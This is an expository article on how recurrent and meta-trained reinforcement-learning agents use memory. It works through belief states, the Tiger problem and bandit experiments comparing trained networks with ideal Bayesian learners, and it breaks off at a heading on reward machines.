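# Memory in recurrent and meta-trained agents: tracking beliefs or valuing the past

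## How the past can matter to an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from reward which actions to take. The agent is usually a neural network, and many of these networks have memory, so their actions can depend on what happened earlier. Such an agent may act differently on two occasions even when everything it can currently see is the same. Several possible reasons for this lead to different predictions about what the agent will do once its surroundings change.

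Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, gave a simple example. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a "road sign" shows which side of the junction the goal is on. It walks down a corridor to the junction and must turn left or right without seeing the goal. The network's input is 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the sign, 101 in the corridor and 010 at the junction, so the input at the junction is the same in every episode. A correct turn earns 4 and a wrong one −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the goal's side is chosen at random for the next. Bakker tried corridors from 5 to 70 steps long, with ten training runs for each length. For corridors of up to 50 steps, every run produced a network that turned correctly.

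The natural explanation is that the agent uses the sign as evidence. It cannot see the goal, the sign carries information about where the goal is, and an agent that could see the goal would no longer need the sign. But an agent could make exactly the same turns because its objective concerns the sequence of events itself, and it aims to turn the way the sign pointed wherever the reward lies. The link between sign and turn may also be a by-product of training that now serves neither purpose, as when a network keeps following signs that no longer carry information.

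All these agents behave identically as long as the sign and goal agree, so we can't tell them apart by watching them in Bakker's maze. Training reinforced this behaviour because agents get the 4 points for reaching the goal and nothing for following the sign itself. We can't infer from this reward what the trained network would do if the goal were in plain view on the side opposite the sign.

### Histories, hidden states and beliefs

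An agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. The *hidden state* consists of the facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the goal's position in the T-maze. The *memory state* is whatever the network carries from one step to the next, as activations or stored context, such as its record of the sign in the T-maze. Machine-learning papers often call those activations "hidden states" too, but here the term refers only to the environment.

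The standard model of such problems starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a function R that gives the expected reward. Both functions depend only on the current state and action, so once the current state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next state or reward. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) has the same components, but the agent can't see the state. Instead, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and the action just taken.

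A goal is *state-based* if the reward at each step depends only on the current state of the environment and the action. A *history-dependent goal* ranks whole sequences of events, so two paths to the same state can differ in value. A delivery robot that earns a point for a parcel on the doorstep has a state-based goal. If it earns the point only when it has visited the depot first, its goal is history-dependent, because the value of the delivered parcel depends on where the robot has been.

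This distinction depends on what counts as the state, so anyone who calls a goal history-dependent has to specify the state. One can always add a record to the state, such as "has called at the depot", and the robot's reward then depends only on the enlarged state. A reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and sets the reward, keeps this kind of record. For the T-maze, the natural choice of state is the agent's position together with the goal's position, and under that choice a goal of obeying signs is history-dependent.

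The remaining notion is the *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain why a single best guess is not enough. In their example, a robot in an office building is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Whether it should stop and look for a landmark depends on how uncertain it is, and a best guess leaves that out.

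The belief state changes with every action and observation. If the old belief state is b, the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right, taken over all the states the agent might have been in, is the probability of arriving in s′ before accounting for the new observation. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arriving in s′. The denominator is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

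Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares, with a goal in the third and the other three looking alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has seen only plain squares, but it is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, because two moves east from square one or two would probably have brought it to the goal.

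The belief state here is the belief that the agent's history justifies, and an outside observer who knows the environment can calculate it. It is an empirical question whether anything inside a trained network corresponds to it.

### Why the belief state is enough

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for optimal action or prediction. When rewards depend on the state, the belief state is a sufficient statistic. In the Liège doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lambrechts credits this result to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling and colleagues explain the reasoning with little mathematics.

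If the immediate reward depends on the state and the action, then an action's expected reward is the average of R(s, a) over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities in the belief state b: Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The probability of each possible next observation depends on b and the chosen action, and the update formula computes the next belief state from b, the action and the observation. None of these calculations uses the history that led to b. The agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose states are belief states, and in an ordinary MDP an agent can choose the best action from the current state alone.

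Lambrechts writes the conclusion as an equation, Q(h, a) = Q′(f(h), a). Q(h, a) is the highest return the agent can expect if it takes action a after history h, f turns a history into a belief state, and Q′ gives the same value from the belief state alone. If two histories lead to the same belief state, each action therefore has the same value after either history.

The equation assumes that reward does not depend on the path. If it does, as when the robot earns a point for visiting the depot first, the weighted sum over current states no longer gives the expected reward, and two histories with the same belief state may call for different actions. The equation also describes the values of actions only under optimal play. It guarantees that some optimal policy depends only on the belief state, but an optimal agent can still use irrelevant history to choose between two equally good actions.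 The guarantee does not cover agents that play badly.

### When the hidden state is the task

Sometimes the agent cannot see which problem it is solving. In *meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL), a designer trains an agent with memory on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it learns to adapt within a task without changing its weights. In the version that *MAMBA* (2024) describes, the agent plays several consecutive episodes of one task; the tasks share states and actions but differ in dynamics and rewards.

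*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats meta-reinforcement learning as a POMDP whose state combines the identity of the task with the agent's situation within it. The task's identity is hidden, and, as *ContraBAR* (2023) points out, it does not change over time, so the agent can keep accumulating evidence about it until the next task begins. The belief state, which is what the agent should believe given that evidence, becomes a distribution over tasks. The agent's effective state is this distribution together with the visible situation, and the resulting problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Bakker's T-maze is a very small example, with two tasks, "goal on the left" and "goal on the right", and a sign at the first step that identifies the task.

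In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent can use past rewards as evidence about its task. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes rewards, along with observations and actions, in the context from which the agent infers its task. For example, an agent might play a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates it doesn't know. Three losses on one lever lower its estimate of what that lever pays, and this alone can lead it to abandon the lever, though it may look as if the losses themselves mattered to it.

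A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it earns the highest expected return given a prior over tasks and correct updating on evidence. *MAMBA* describes this policy as generally history-dependent. The term is correct but easy to misread, because it refers only to the policy's input. The policy's goal can still depend entirely on states. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) concludes that recurrent meta-trained agents can be viewed as learning to act optimally in partially observable environments made up of related tasks. Experiments on bandit problems can check this claim against exact calculations.

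### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the treasure's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. It may also listen, for a reward of −1. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 or from the other side with probability 0.15. Opening a door ends the round, and the tiger goes behind a random door for the next one.

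The agent starts at even odds that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update formula reduces to multiplying odds. Each growl heard on the left multiplies these odds by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each growl heard on the right divides them by the same number.

| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
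|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, right, left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The second row comes from 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. An agent that is 85% sure which door is safe should not open it, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the treasure. A second growl on the same side raises the probability to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97, and opening the door then has a positive expected reward. If the second growl comes from the right instead, it cancels the first, and a third growl from the left returns the belief to 0.85, the same value as after the first growl.

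If the agent has one decision left and the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. The right-hand door therefore beats listening only when p exceeds 0.9, and the left-hand door only when p is below 0.1. Each option's value is linear in p, so the best attainable value is the maximum of three lines. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves the general result that, with finitely many decisions left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. This convexity is why information has value, since the agent does better when p is near 0 or 1 than when it is near the middle.

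Kaelbling and colleagues found a simple optimal rule for an agent that discounts future rewards, has no fixed end to its life, and initially considers the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then opens the opposite door. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required lead rose to five. The agent needs only a counter to follow the rule, because the lead determines the belief state exactly. So a network can solve the Tiger problem perfectly without storing an explicit probability such as 0.97.

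### The same-belief test

The *same-belief test* checks what an agent uses its past for by comparing its choices after two different histories that justify the same belief state. For example, the histories "left" and "left, right, left" differ in length, content and total listening penalty, but both justify a belief of 0.85. An agent that has a state-based goal and treats growls purely as evidence has no reason to act differently after one than after the other. If an agent listens again after "left" but opens a door after "left, right, left", something in the history is influencing it beyond the evidence about the tiger.

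This test is fair only if the beliefs are calculated from the agent's own prior, meaning the assumptions about the environment that its training supports. If an agent was trained in a version of the game where the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 between listens, it should give recent growls more weight than old ones. The probability of a tiger on the left is then about 0.89 after "right, left, left" and about 0.52 after "left, left, right". An experimenter who assumed a stationary tiger would calculate 0.85 for both and mistake correct inference for a preference about the order of events.

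Uncertainty about the accuracy of listening causes a milder version of the same problem. If the agent's training leaves it equally likely that growls are 85% or 65% reliable, one growl on the left justifies a belief of 0.75, while "left, right, left" justifies about 0.72, because conflicting growls are evidence of lower reliability. Reordering the same growls avoids this problem. If the tiger stays put and every growl is equally reliable, "left, left, right", "left, right, left" and "right, left, left" justify the same belief, whatever the reliability and starting odds.

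Ties between actions are also a problem. After "left, right" or "right, left", the belief is 0.5, and if the experimenter then removes the option of listening, both doors are worth −45. An agent can always open the door opposite the last growl without lowering its expected reward, so the fact that its choice depends on the order of the growls is weak evidence about its goal. Near-ties are almost as bad in a trained network, where a small error in estimated value can flip the choice. The informative comparisons are those where one action is clearly better. For example, at a belief of 0.85 with one decision left, listening is worth −1 and the better door is worth −6.5.

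The number of decisions remaining also matters. At a belief of 0.97, the agent should open the right-hand door if it has one decision left, but listen if it has two. With two left, opening immediately is worth 5.7, because the tiger then moves to a random door and the best last decision is to listen, for a reward of −1. Listening first and then choosing is worth 6.6. If a game has a fixed number of decisions, an agent that has heard "left" has two more decisions remaining than one that has heard "left, right, left", and that difference alone can justify different choices. The histories being compared should therefore have equal length, or the agent should be able to expect the same future after both.

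Reordered growls also meet that requirement, but they are awkward to test. In a long game, a good player opens a door after "left, left" and never hears a third growl. To compare its choice after "left, left, right" with its choices after the other orderings, an experimenter has to make it listen again. This puts it in a situation that its own play would not produce and that it may have rarely met in training.

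### The revealed-state test

A more direct approach, the *revealed-state test*, shows the agent the hidden state and checks whether its choices still depend on the past. In the Tiger problem, one could put a window in each door. If the tiger is visibly on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10, whatever the agent heard before. In the T-maze, one could make the goal visible from the junction. An agent that used the sign as evidence should then go straight to the goal, even if the sign pointed the other way, but an agent whose goal is to obey signs should still follow the sign.

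This test doesn't require the experimenter to calculate beliefs, but it works only if the agent can interpret the signal that reveals the tiger. A network that never saw a window in training has no learned response to one. The window may have no effect, or an arbitrary one, and the agent will keep choosing based on the growls because it has nothing else to use. A sensible control is to reveal the tiger before the agent has heard any growls. If the agent then reliably opens the door without the tiger, the signal works, and the experimenter can combine it with misleading growls.

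The signal must also be as reliable in the agent's experience as the experimenter intends. If windows in training showed the truth only 85% of the time, a glimpse of the tiger is no better evidence than another growl, and the agent is right to trust two earlier growls from the other side over it. The signal must reveal everything hidden that affects future reward. In meta-RL, this means the whole task, because an agent that knows which lever gives the most reward today but suspects that the levers may change still has good reason to keep track of the past. As in the same-belief test, results can mislead when actions are equally good or the time remaining differs.

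When the conditions hold and the dependence on the past disappears, the best explanation is that the agent was using the past as evidence about the hidden state. When the dependence persists, the agent may have a history-dependent goal, or the dependence may be a by-product of training, and the test alone can't distinguish the two. It can help to check whether the agent acts to bring about the history that such a goal would require. Suppose an agent's goal rewards it for opening a door only after it has heard a growl from each side. After "left, left", it has a reason to keep listening, despite the penalty, until it hears a growl from the right, even if it can already see the tiger. An agent that is merely sensitive to the order of past growls has no such reason.

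### How networks carry the past forward

A recurrent network keeps a memory state of fixed size and rewrites it at every step. Lambrechts gives the general form as zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁, xₜ), where zₜ is the memory state, xₜ combines the latest observation with the previous action, and u is a learned function. The network then calculates its output from zₜ. The belief update has the same form, since it computes a new belief state from the old one, the previous action and the latest observation. A recurrent network is therefore well suited to learning the belief update, although its design doesn't require it to.

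Bakker's network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with memory cells whose contents do not decay on their own. Learned gates control when information enters a cell, when it affects the output and when the cell resets. In the T-maze, a cell can store the sign from the start and keep it while the agent moves down the corridor. An older recurrent design without such cells worked only in shorter corridors, because the learning signal that should connect the turn with the sign tends to vanish over long delays.

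A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead stores representations of its past inputs in a context and computes, at each step, how much weight each should have in the next output. It doesn't have to compress the past into a fixed-size summary, so an early observation can remain available in detail. But the context has a limited length. Once the sign drops out of it, the network can use the sign only if something still in the context carries the information. Bakker had already noted this weakness in older methods with a fixed window of recent observations.

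Designers can explicitly train part of a meta-RL agent to infer the task, or they can give the network its raw history and train it only on reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls the latter approach "black box". Ni and Eysenbach (2022), in *Recurrent model-free RL can be a strong baseline for many POMDPs*, found that this approach often performs at least as well as more specialised methods. The same reward signal trains the network both to infer the hidden state and to choose actions.

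Reward shapes the memory state only through the actions that state produces. If the order of the growls never affected reward in training, the network had little pressure to discard it, and some trace of the order may remain in the memory state. The trace can affect choices when two actions are nearly equal in value, or when an experimenter presents a combination of inputs that never appeared in training. Such a network fails the same-belief test even though nobody gave it a history-dependent goal.

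## Meta-trained bandit players compared with ideal Bayesian learners

In a *bandit problem*, a player has a limited number of pulls to spread across several levers, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. The player doesn't know these chances and can learn about a lever only by pulling it, so each pull may pay and also informs later pulls. Bandits are useful for studying how an agent uses its past because, in the simpler ones, researchers can calculate what an ideal learner would do after any history.

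Memory-based meta-RL in its present form began with two papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). Both groups trained recurrent networks on many related tasks.

Duan's group used a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and Wang's group used an LSTM. Wang and colleagues ran four bandit experiments and two on MDPs, partly to see whether a network could learn when to explore and when to settle on the best lever found so far. They also gave the network the current time step in the bandit experiments, which shows how many pulls remain if the game has a fixed length. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), both kinds of agent did almost as well on simple tasks as asymptotically optimal algorithms, whose performance approaches the best possible as play continues.

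### Why training on sampled tasks leads to Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why such agents should do well. Let θ stand for the hidden facts of a task, such as the payout rates of the levers, and let P(θ) be the probability that the designer draws θ in training. The average return of a policy π over all tasks is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[return | π, θ]

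Designers usually can't compute this sum, so they draw a task at random, let the agent play it, record the return and repeat. The mean return is a Monte Carlo estimate of J(π) that becomes more accurate as the number of games grows. A Bayes-optimal policy with prior P(θ) maximises J(π), so training an agent to raise its average return pushes it towards Bayes-optimal play, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior.

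The agent is given neither θ nor Bayes' rule, so its updating has to come from the training games. Suppose a lever wins with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and the designer draws the two kinds equally often. In 1,000 training games, about 500 have the good lever and 500 the poor one. The first pull wins in about 400 of the good-lever games and 100 of the poor-lever games. The network has received the same inputs in all 500 games that opened with a win, so it must respond to them all in the same way. About four fifths of these games have the good lever, which matches the probability of 0.8 that Bayes' rule gives for the good lever after one win.

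The second pull wins in about 400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 340 of those 500 games, or 68%. If the network's task is to predict the next outcome, its best forecast after a win is 0.68. Training reaches this number by fitting what usually happens next, without anyone calculating a posterior, the updated distribution over θ. Ortega and colleagues put the general point this way: the sampled games are already filtered according to Bayes' rule. Among games that share a history h, each next observation x occurs with probability

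P(x | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

which is the ideal learner's forecast.

In prediction tasks, a network that assigns probability q to the outcome that occurs receives a training penalty of −log q. Averaged over all games with the same history h, this penalty is smallest when the network's forecast equals P(x | h), the probability of outcome x given that history. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975.

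Choosing actions is harder. The agent's history includes its own past actions, but it chose them without knowing θ, so they provide no evidence about θ beyond the resulting observations. The value of an action also depends on how well the agent plays afterwards, so training has to improve the policy while estimating the values. Ortega and colleagues describe one procedure in which the network estimates the total future reward of each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next action. The agent starts by choosing almost at random and gradually shifts to the actions with the highest estimates. If training succeeds completely, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the posterior, including any benefit from what it would learn by taking that action.

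Ortega and colleagues also describe an agent that learns to imitate experts who know θ. It updates on evidence in the same way, but chooses each action with the probability that an expert would choose it. This rule is called Thompson sampling. The agent doesn't plan its exploration and is generally not Bayes-optimal, so an agent can treat the past purely as evidence and still fall short of the best possible return.

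The argument concerns the optimum of training, which a real network may not reach. To reach it, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and the training algorithm must find that policy. Binz and colleagues consider the first condition fairly harmless, since a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees the second, although in practice similar procedures often produce close approximations to Bayesian inference.

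### Two orders, one belief

Suppose a lever's win probability θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This prior is the Beta(1,1) distribution. A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α+β) and density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ after a win and by 1−θ after a loss, then rescales it, so each win adds 1 to α and each loss adds 1 to β.

| Pulls so far | Win, loss, win | Loss, win, win |
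|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1), mean 0.50 | Beta(1,1), mean 0.50 |
| 1 | Beta(2,1), mean 0.67 | Beta(1,2), mean 0.33 |
| 2 | Beta(2,2), mean 0.50 | Beta(2,2), mean 0.50 |
| 3 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 |

The two sequences have probabilities θ(1−θ)θ and (1−θ)θθ, which are equal for every θ. An ideal learner therefore has the same belief after either one and no reason to act differently. The lever's payout rate is fixed, so the two wins that end the second sequence don't indicate a "hot" period, though a human gambler might think they do. The pair suits the same-belief test because both histories contain three pulls and leave the same number to come.

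For each lever, the ideal learner needs to remember only the numbers of wins and losses. The mean alone would not be enough, because an untried lever and one with 50 wins and 50 losses both have a mean of 0.5, but the untried one could still be much better.

An ideal Bayesian learner may choose a lever with a lower expected payoff because what it learns can improve later choices. Suppose lever A has won five times and lost four, so the learner's belief about it is Beta(6,5), with a mean of 0.545. Nobody has pulled lever B, so its mean is 0.5. With one pull left, the learner should choose A. With two left, it should choose B. If B wins, its mean rises to 0.667 and the learner pulls it again. If B loses, the learner switches to A. This plan earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.545 = 1.106 on average, while starting with A earns 1.091. The learner chooses B to maximise its expected winnings, though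 an observer might think it was bored with A or liked novelty.

Working out such plans directly takes a great deal of computation as the number of pulls grows. For one class of problems, *Gittins indices* provide a shortcut. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an index as a number for each lever, calculated from that lever's own wins and pulls, that combines the expected payoff with the value of the information a pull would provide. Gittins proved that always pulling the lever with the highest index balances exploration and exploitation optimally for a player who discounts future rewards and plays indefinitely. In a game with a fixed end, indices calculated for endless play overvalue information near the end.

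### Fourteen tasks with known answers

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal learner's behaviour. In ten, the network predicted a sequence of random observations: coin tosses, draws with three possible outcomes, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. At the start of each 20-step episode, the program drew the hidden parameters from a known prior.

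The agents were LSTMs with memory states of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights, running 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits. The ideal bandit player used Gittins indices.

Mikulik and colleagues compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average extra penalty for using the network's forecasts instead of the ideal learner's. They summed it over the 20 steps of each episode and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For the coin with a Beta(1,1) prior, the median divergence across networks was 3.178 before training and 0.006 after it. The trained figure averages 0.0003 per prediction, about the divergence produced by forecasting 0.612 when the ideal forecast is 0.600.

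This average is too small for the order of the tosses to influence forecasts much. If a network regularly gave very different forecasts after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, at least one of them would be far from 0.6, and the average would be larger. However, an average over random episodes can be small even if the network makes big errors after rare histories.

Mikulik and colleagues compared average rewards in the bandits because several policies can be optimal, so comparing actions directly would have been misleading. In the bandit with Beta(1,1) priors, the gap between the network and the ideal player shrank from 0.109 to 0.005 during training. These numbers seem to be rewards per pull, since a player who chooses at random falls about two wins short of good play over 20 pulls. If so, the trained network averaged about 0.1 fewer wins per 20-pull game than the ideal player.

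The reward measure doesn't count harmless differences as errors, so it also can't detect a habit that doesn't affect reward. A network that settles ties by returning to the lever that won most recently would score as well as one that chooses at random. The result does show that any such influence of the past on these networks' choices must have reduced reward very little on the training tasks. An agent that strongly preferred levers on a winning streak would often stay with the wrong lever and lose more than a tenth of a win.

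Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks through training. The ten runs differed at first, then approached the ideal learner's behaviour along similar paths. The networks learned different parts of the task at different times, so they improved unevenly across the episode. A half-trained network can therefore use evidence well at one point in a game and badly at another, without having any unusual goal.

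The experiments also included networks without recurrent memory that saw only a fixed window of recent steps. These networks performed much worse with short windows. Extending the window to the full episode restored almost all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others performance stopped improving before it reached the LSTM's level. These agents also had to rely on the past, and their mistakes came from seeing too little of it or using it poorly.

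### Simulating one agent with the other

A network's choices can match the ideal learner's whether it keeps counts of wins and losses or stores the whole sequence and works out an answer at each step. Ortega and colleagues describe the trained agent as a *state machine*, a system that moves from one memory state to another with each input and produces an output. For coin tosses with a Beta(1,1) prior, the smallest ideal machine has one state for each pair of heads and tails counts. It predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The sequences "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to the same state, so a diagram of the machine looks like a lattice. After 19 tosses there are 524,288 possible sequences but only 20 possible states.

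Ortega and colleagues trained a small predictor with 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the picture closely resembled the lattice. But they noted that training doesn't force a network to use the smallest possible machine. Two memory states can represent the same counts without penalty, and networks with different starting weights can end up with different machines.

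Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely meta-trained networks match ideal Bayesian learners by testing whether each could simulate the other. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that, on the same inputs, the translated states follow the first machine's transition rules and the outputs agree. Two machines that can simulate each other are computationally equivalent. Because the networks have continuous memory states, the researchers looked for approximate translations.

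The researchers gave both agents identical inputs, which in the bandits were the actions and rewards from the trained network's own games. They then reduced the network's memory to its two to four main directions of variation, matching the number of values the ideal learner needs to track. They trained a separate small neural network on 500 episodes to translate between the reduced memory and the ideal learner's state, and tested it on another 500. They measured how far the translated states were from the true ones (*state dissimilarity*) and how much the outputs changed when one agent replaced the other (*output dissimilarity*).

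The table gives median output dissimilarities for six of the tasks after training, along with the behavioural gaps. The first three rows are in units of divergence and the last three in units of reward.

| Task and prior | Behavioural gap before training | Behavioural gap after training | Ideal learner simulates network | Network simulates ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1,1) | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
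| Three outcomes, uniform prior | 3.755 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian prediction, mean drawn from Normal(1,1) | 25.304 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.746 |
| Win-or-lose bandit, both levers Beta(1,1) | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Win-or-lose bandit, Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian bandit, means drawn from Normal(0,1) | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |

The ideal learner simulates the trained networks well, but the networks often fail to simulate the ideal learner, sometimes badly. In the first bandit, running the network from translated states lost 0.104 in reward, almost as much as the gap between an untrained network and the ideal player. In the second bandit, the loss was only 0.008. One of the two exponential tasks doesn't fit the pattern, with dissimilarities of 0.842 when the ideal learner simulated the network and 0.412 in the other direction,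 but Mikulik and colleagues warn of numerical problems in estimating the divergence for these tasks.

Their explanation is that the networks keep distinctions that the ideal learner discards. Suppose a network is in one memory state after heads-tails-heads and in another after tails-heads-heads. Both states can translate to "two heads, one tail", so the ideal learner can easily simulate the network. For the network to simulate the ideal learner, "two heads, one tail" would have to translate to two different memory states at once. A fitted translation can give only one state, perhaps a point between the two that the network has never reached, and the network's output from that point may be poor.

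Mikulik and colleagues offer this as the most likely explanation, and Ortega and colleagues had given a reason to expect it. But the coin sequences only illustrate what might happen, and the simulation scores do not show which distinctions the networks kept.

The method may also have contributed to the failure. To put a translated state into a network, the researchers set only its main directions of variation (four of 512 in a win-or-lose bandit) and gave the others their average values. The main directions accounted for 96% of the variation in the Beta(1,1) bandit, but the remaining 4% could still affect the choice of lever. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2020) suggested that the networks might have learned accidental correlations in the training data. All three explanations are compatible with nearly ideal behaviour during training.

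### Beliefs in networks that have learned nothing

By state dissimilarity, a network with random weights surprisingly represented the ideal learner's beliefs about as well as one trained for 100 million steps. The dissimilarity from translating the network's memory into the ideal learner's state fell from 0.036 before training to 0.023 after it in the first win-or-lose bandit, but rose from 0.028 to 0.040 in the second.

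Mikulik and colleagues suspect a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights responds a little differently to every sequence of inputs, so each history is likely to leave a distinct trace in its memory, even though the network has not learned to use it. A flexible translator can then work out the counts of wins and losses from that trace, much as someone could count them from a complete transcript.

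Being able to read a belief out of memory is thus weak evidence that the agent uses it. Another NeurIPS reviewer had a related doubt and couldn't tell how much of the structural result came from the translator, which is itself a network with three hidden layers. The untrained networks help answer this because they show how much the method finds before any learning. In the coin task with a Beta(1,1) prior, training reduced the state dissimilarity from 0.343 to 0.031, so the counts did become much easier to read from the main directions of the memory, but the bandits provide no such contrast.

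The output scores in the successful direction add less evidence than they seem to. If a translator can recover the ideal learner's state from a network's memory, and the network already behaves like the ideal learner, then the ideal learner's outputs from the recovered states will match the network's. A network that stored every history verbatim and recalculated its forecast from scratch at each step could also pass. Putting the ideal learner's state into the network and checking whether the network continues correctly is a harder test, and many of the networks failed it.

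The behavioural comparison is therefore the strongest evidence that these agents use their past as an ideal learner would. The simulations show that the agents' memory contains enough information to do so, but not how compactly they store it. Researchers have since extended the comparison to mazes and the Tiger problem.

### Away from the training tasks

An ideal learner's beliefs depend on its prior, which in these experiments means its training tasks. One of the coins came from a Beta(1,5) prior, under which heads are rare. After heads-tails-heads, an ideal learner with this prior holds the belief Beta(3,6) and forecasts heads with probability 0.33, whereas one with a Beta(1,1) prior forecasts 0.60. If an experimenter gave the first learner coins with uniformly distributed biases, its forecasts of heads would look persistently too low, but they would still be correct inferences given its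 training tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that designers can also shape an agent's attitude to risk by making the choice of training tasks depend on the agent's performance.

With a fixed prior, the ideal learner's rule gives a definite belief after any history that the prior allows, but a trained network's response to a combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises. Ortega and colleagues are particularly concerned about sequences longer than those in training. Mikulik and colleagues tested a mild version of this by running networks trained on 20 steps for 30, with payout rates and biases still drawn from the training priors. The networks continued to behave much like the ideal learner.

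The NeurIPS reviewer who suggested accidental correlations wanted tests on tasks outside the training set, expecting that differences in memory might lead to different behaviour there. The distinctions that the agents keep in memory make this plausible. A trace of the order of wins and losses that did little harm in training might affect choices if the levers' payout rates began to drift.

Comparing agents with an ideal Bayesian learner becomes difficult on larger problems. Igl, Shiarlis and colleagues, who worked on variBAD, a method for learning approximately Bayes-optimal policies, note that computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Without the exact policy, a researcher can't easily tell whether an agent's response to its history reflects a good inference or a bad one. Mikulik and colleagues suggest using simulation to compare trained agents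 with each other, which doesn't require an optimal agent, but two agents could match perfectly and still share the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether training would get as close to the optimum on harder tasks. A NeurIPS reviewer was startled by the number of training steps needed for a problem as simple as a two-armed bandit, and argued that success there is little guide to performance on tasks such as chess or Go, where the best decision is a complicated function of the evidence. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but doubted that tasks with exact solutions resemble problems of real significance. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and call for more work on what meta-learning produces in other cases.

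Their networks were also never given the revealed-state test, because they received either observations or their own actions and rewards, but no signal that revealed a lever's payout rate.

In the theory behind these experiments, Ortega and colleagues allow the reward at each step to depend on the whole past, so the agent's goal need not be state-based. If a designer gave a bonus for every win that came directly after a loss, "win, loss" and "loss, win" on the same lever would still lead to the same belief, Beta(2,2), but a fully trained agent would need to remember the last result as well as the counts. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandits, the reward depended only on the lever the agent had just pulled, so their networks didn't need to remember the last result separately.

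## Tasks that reward a sequence of events

Some tasks require an agent to remember the past even when it can see everything about the present. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant has to follow a fixed order of operations, and some legal procedures require documents to arrive in a particular order. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) give both examples in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* and suggest that such tasks may be the norm in practice. A reward is called *Markov* if it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state), and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier events.

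### Reward machines

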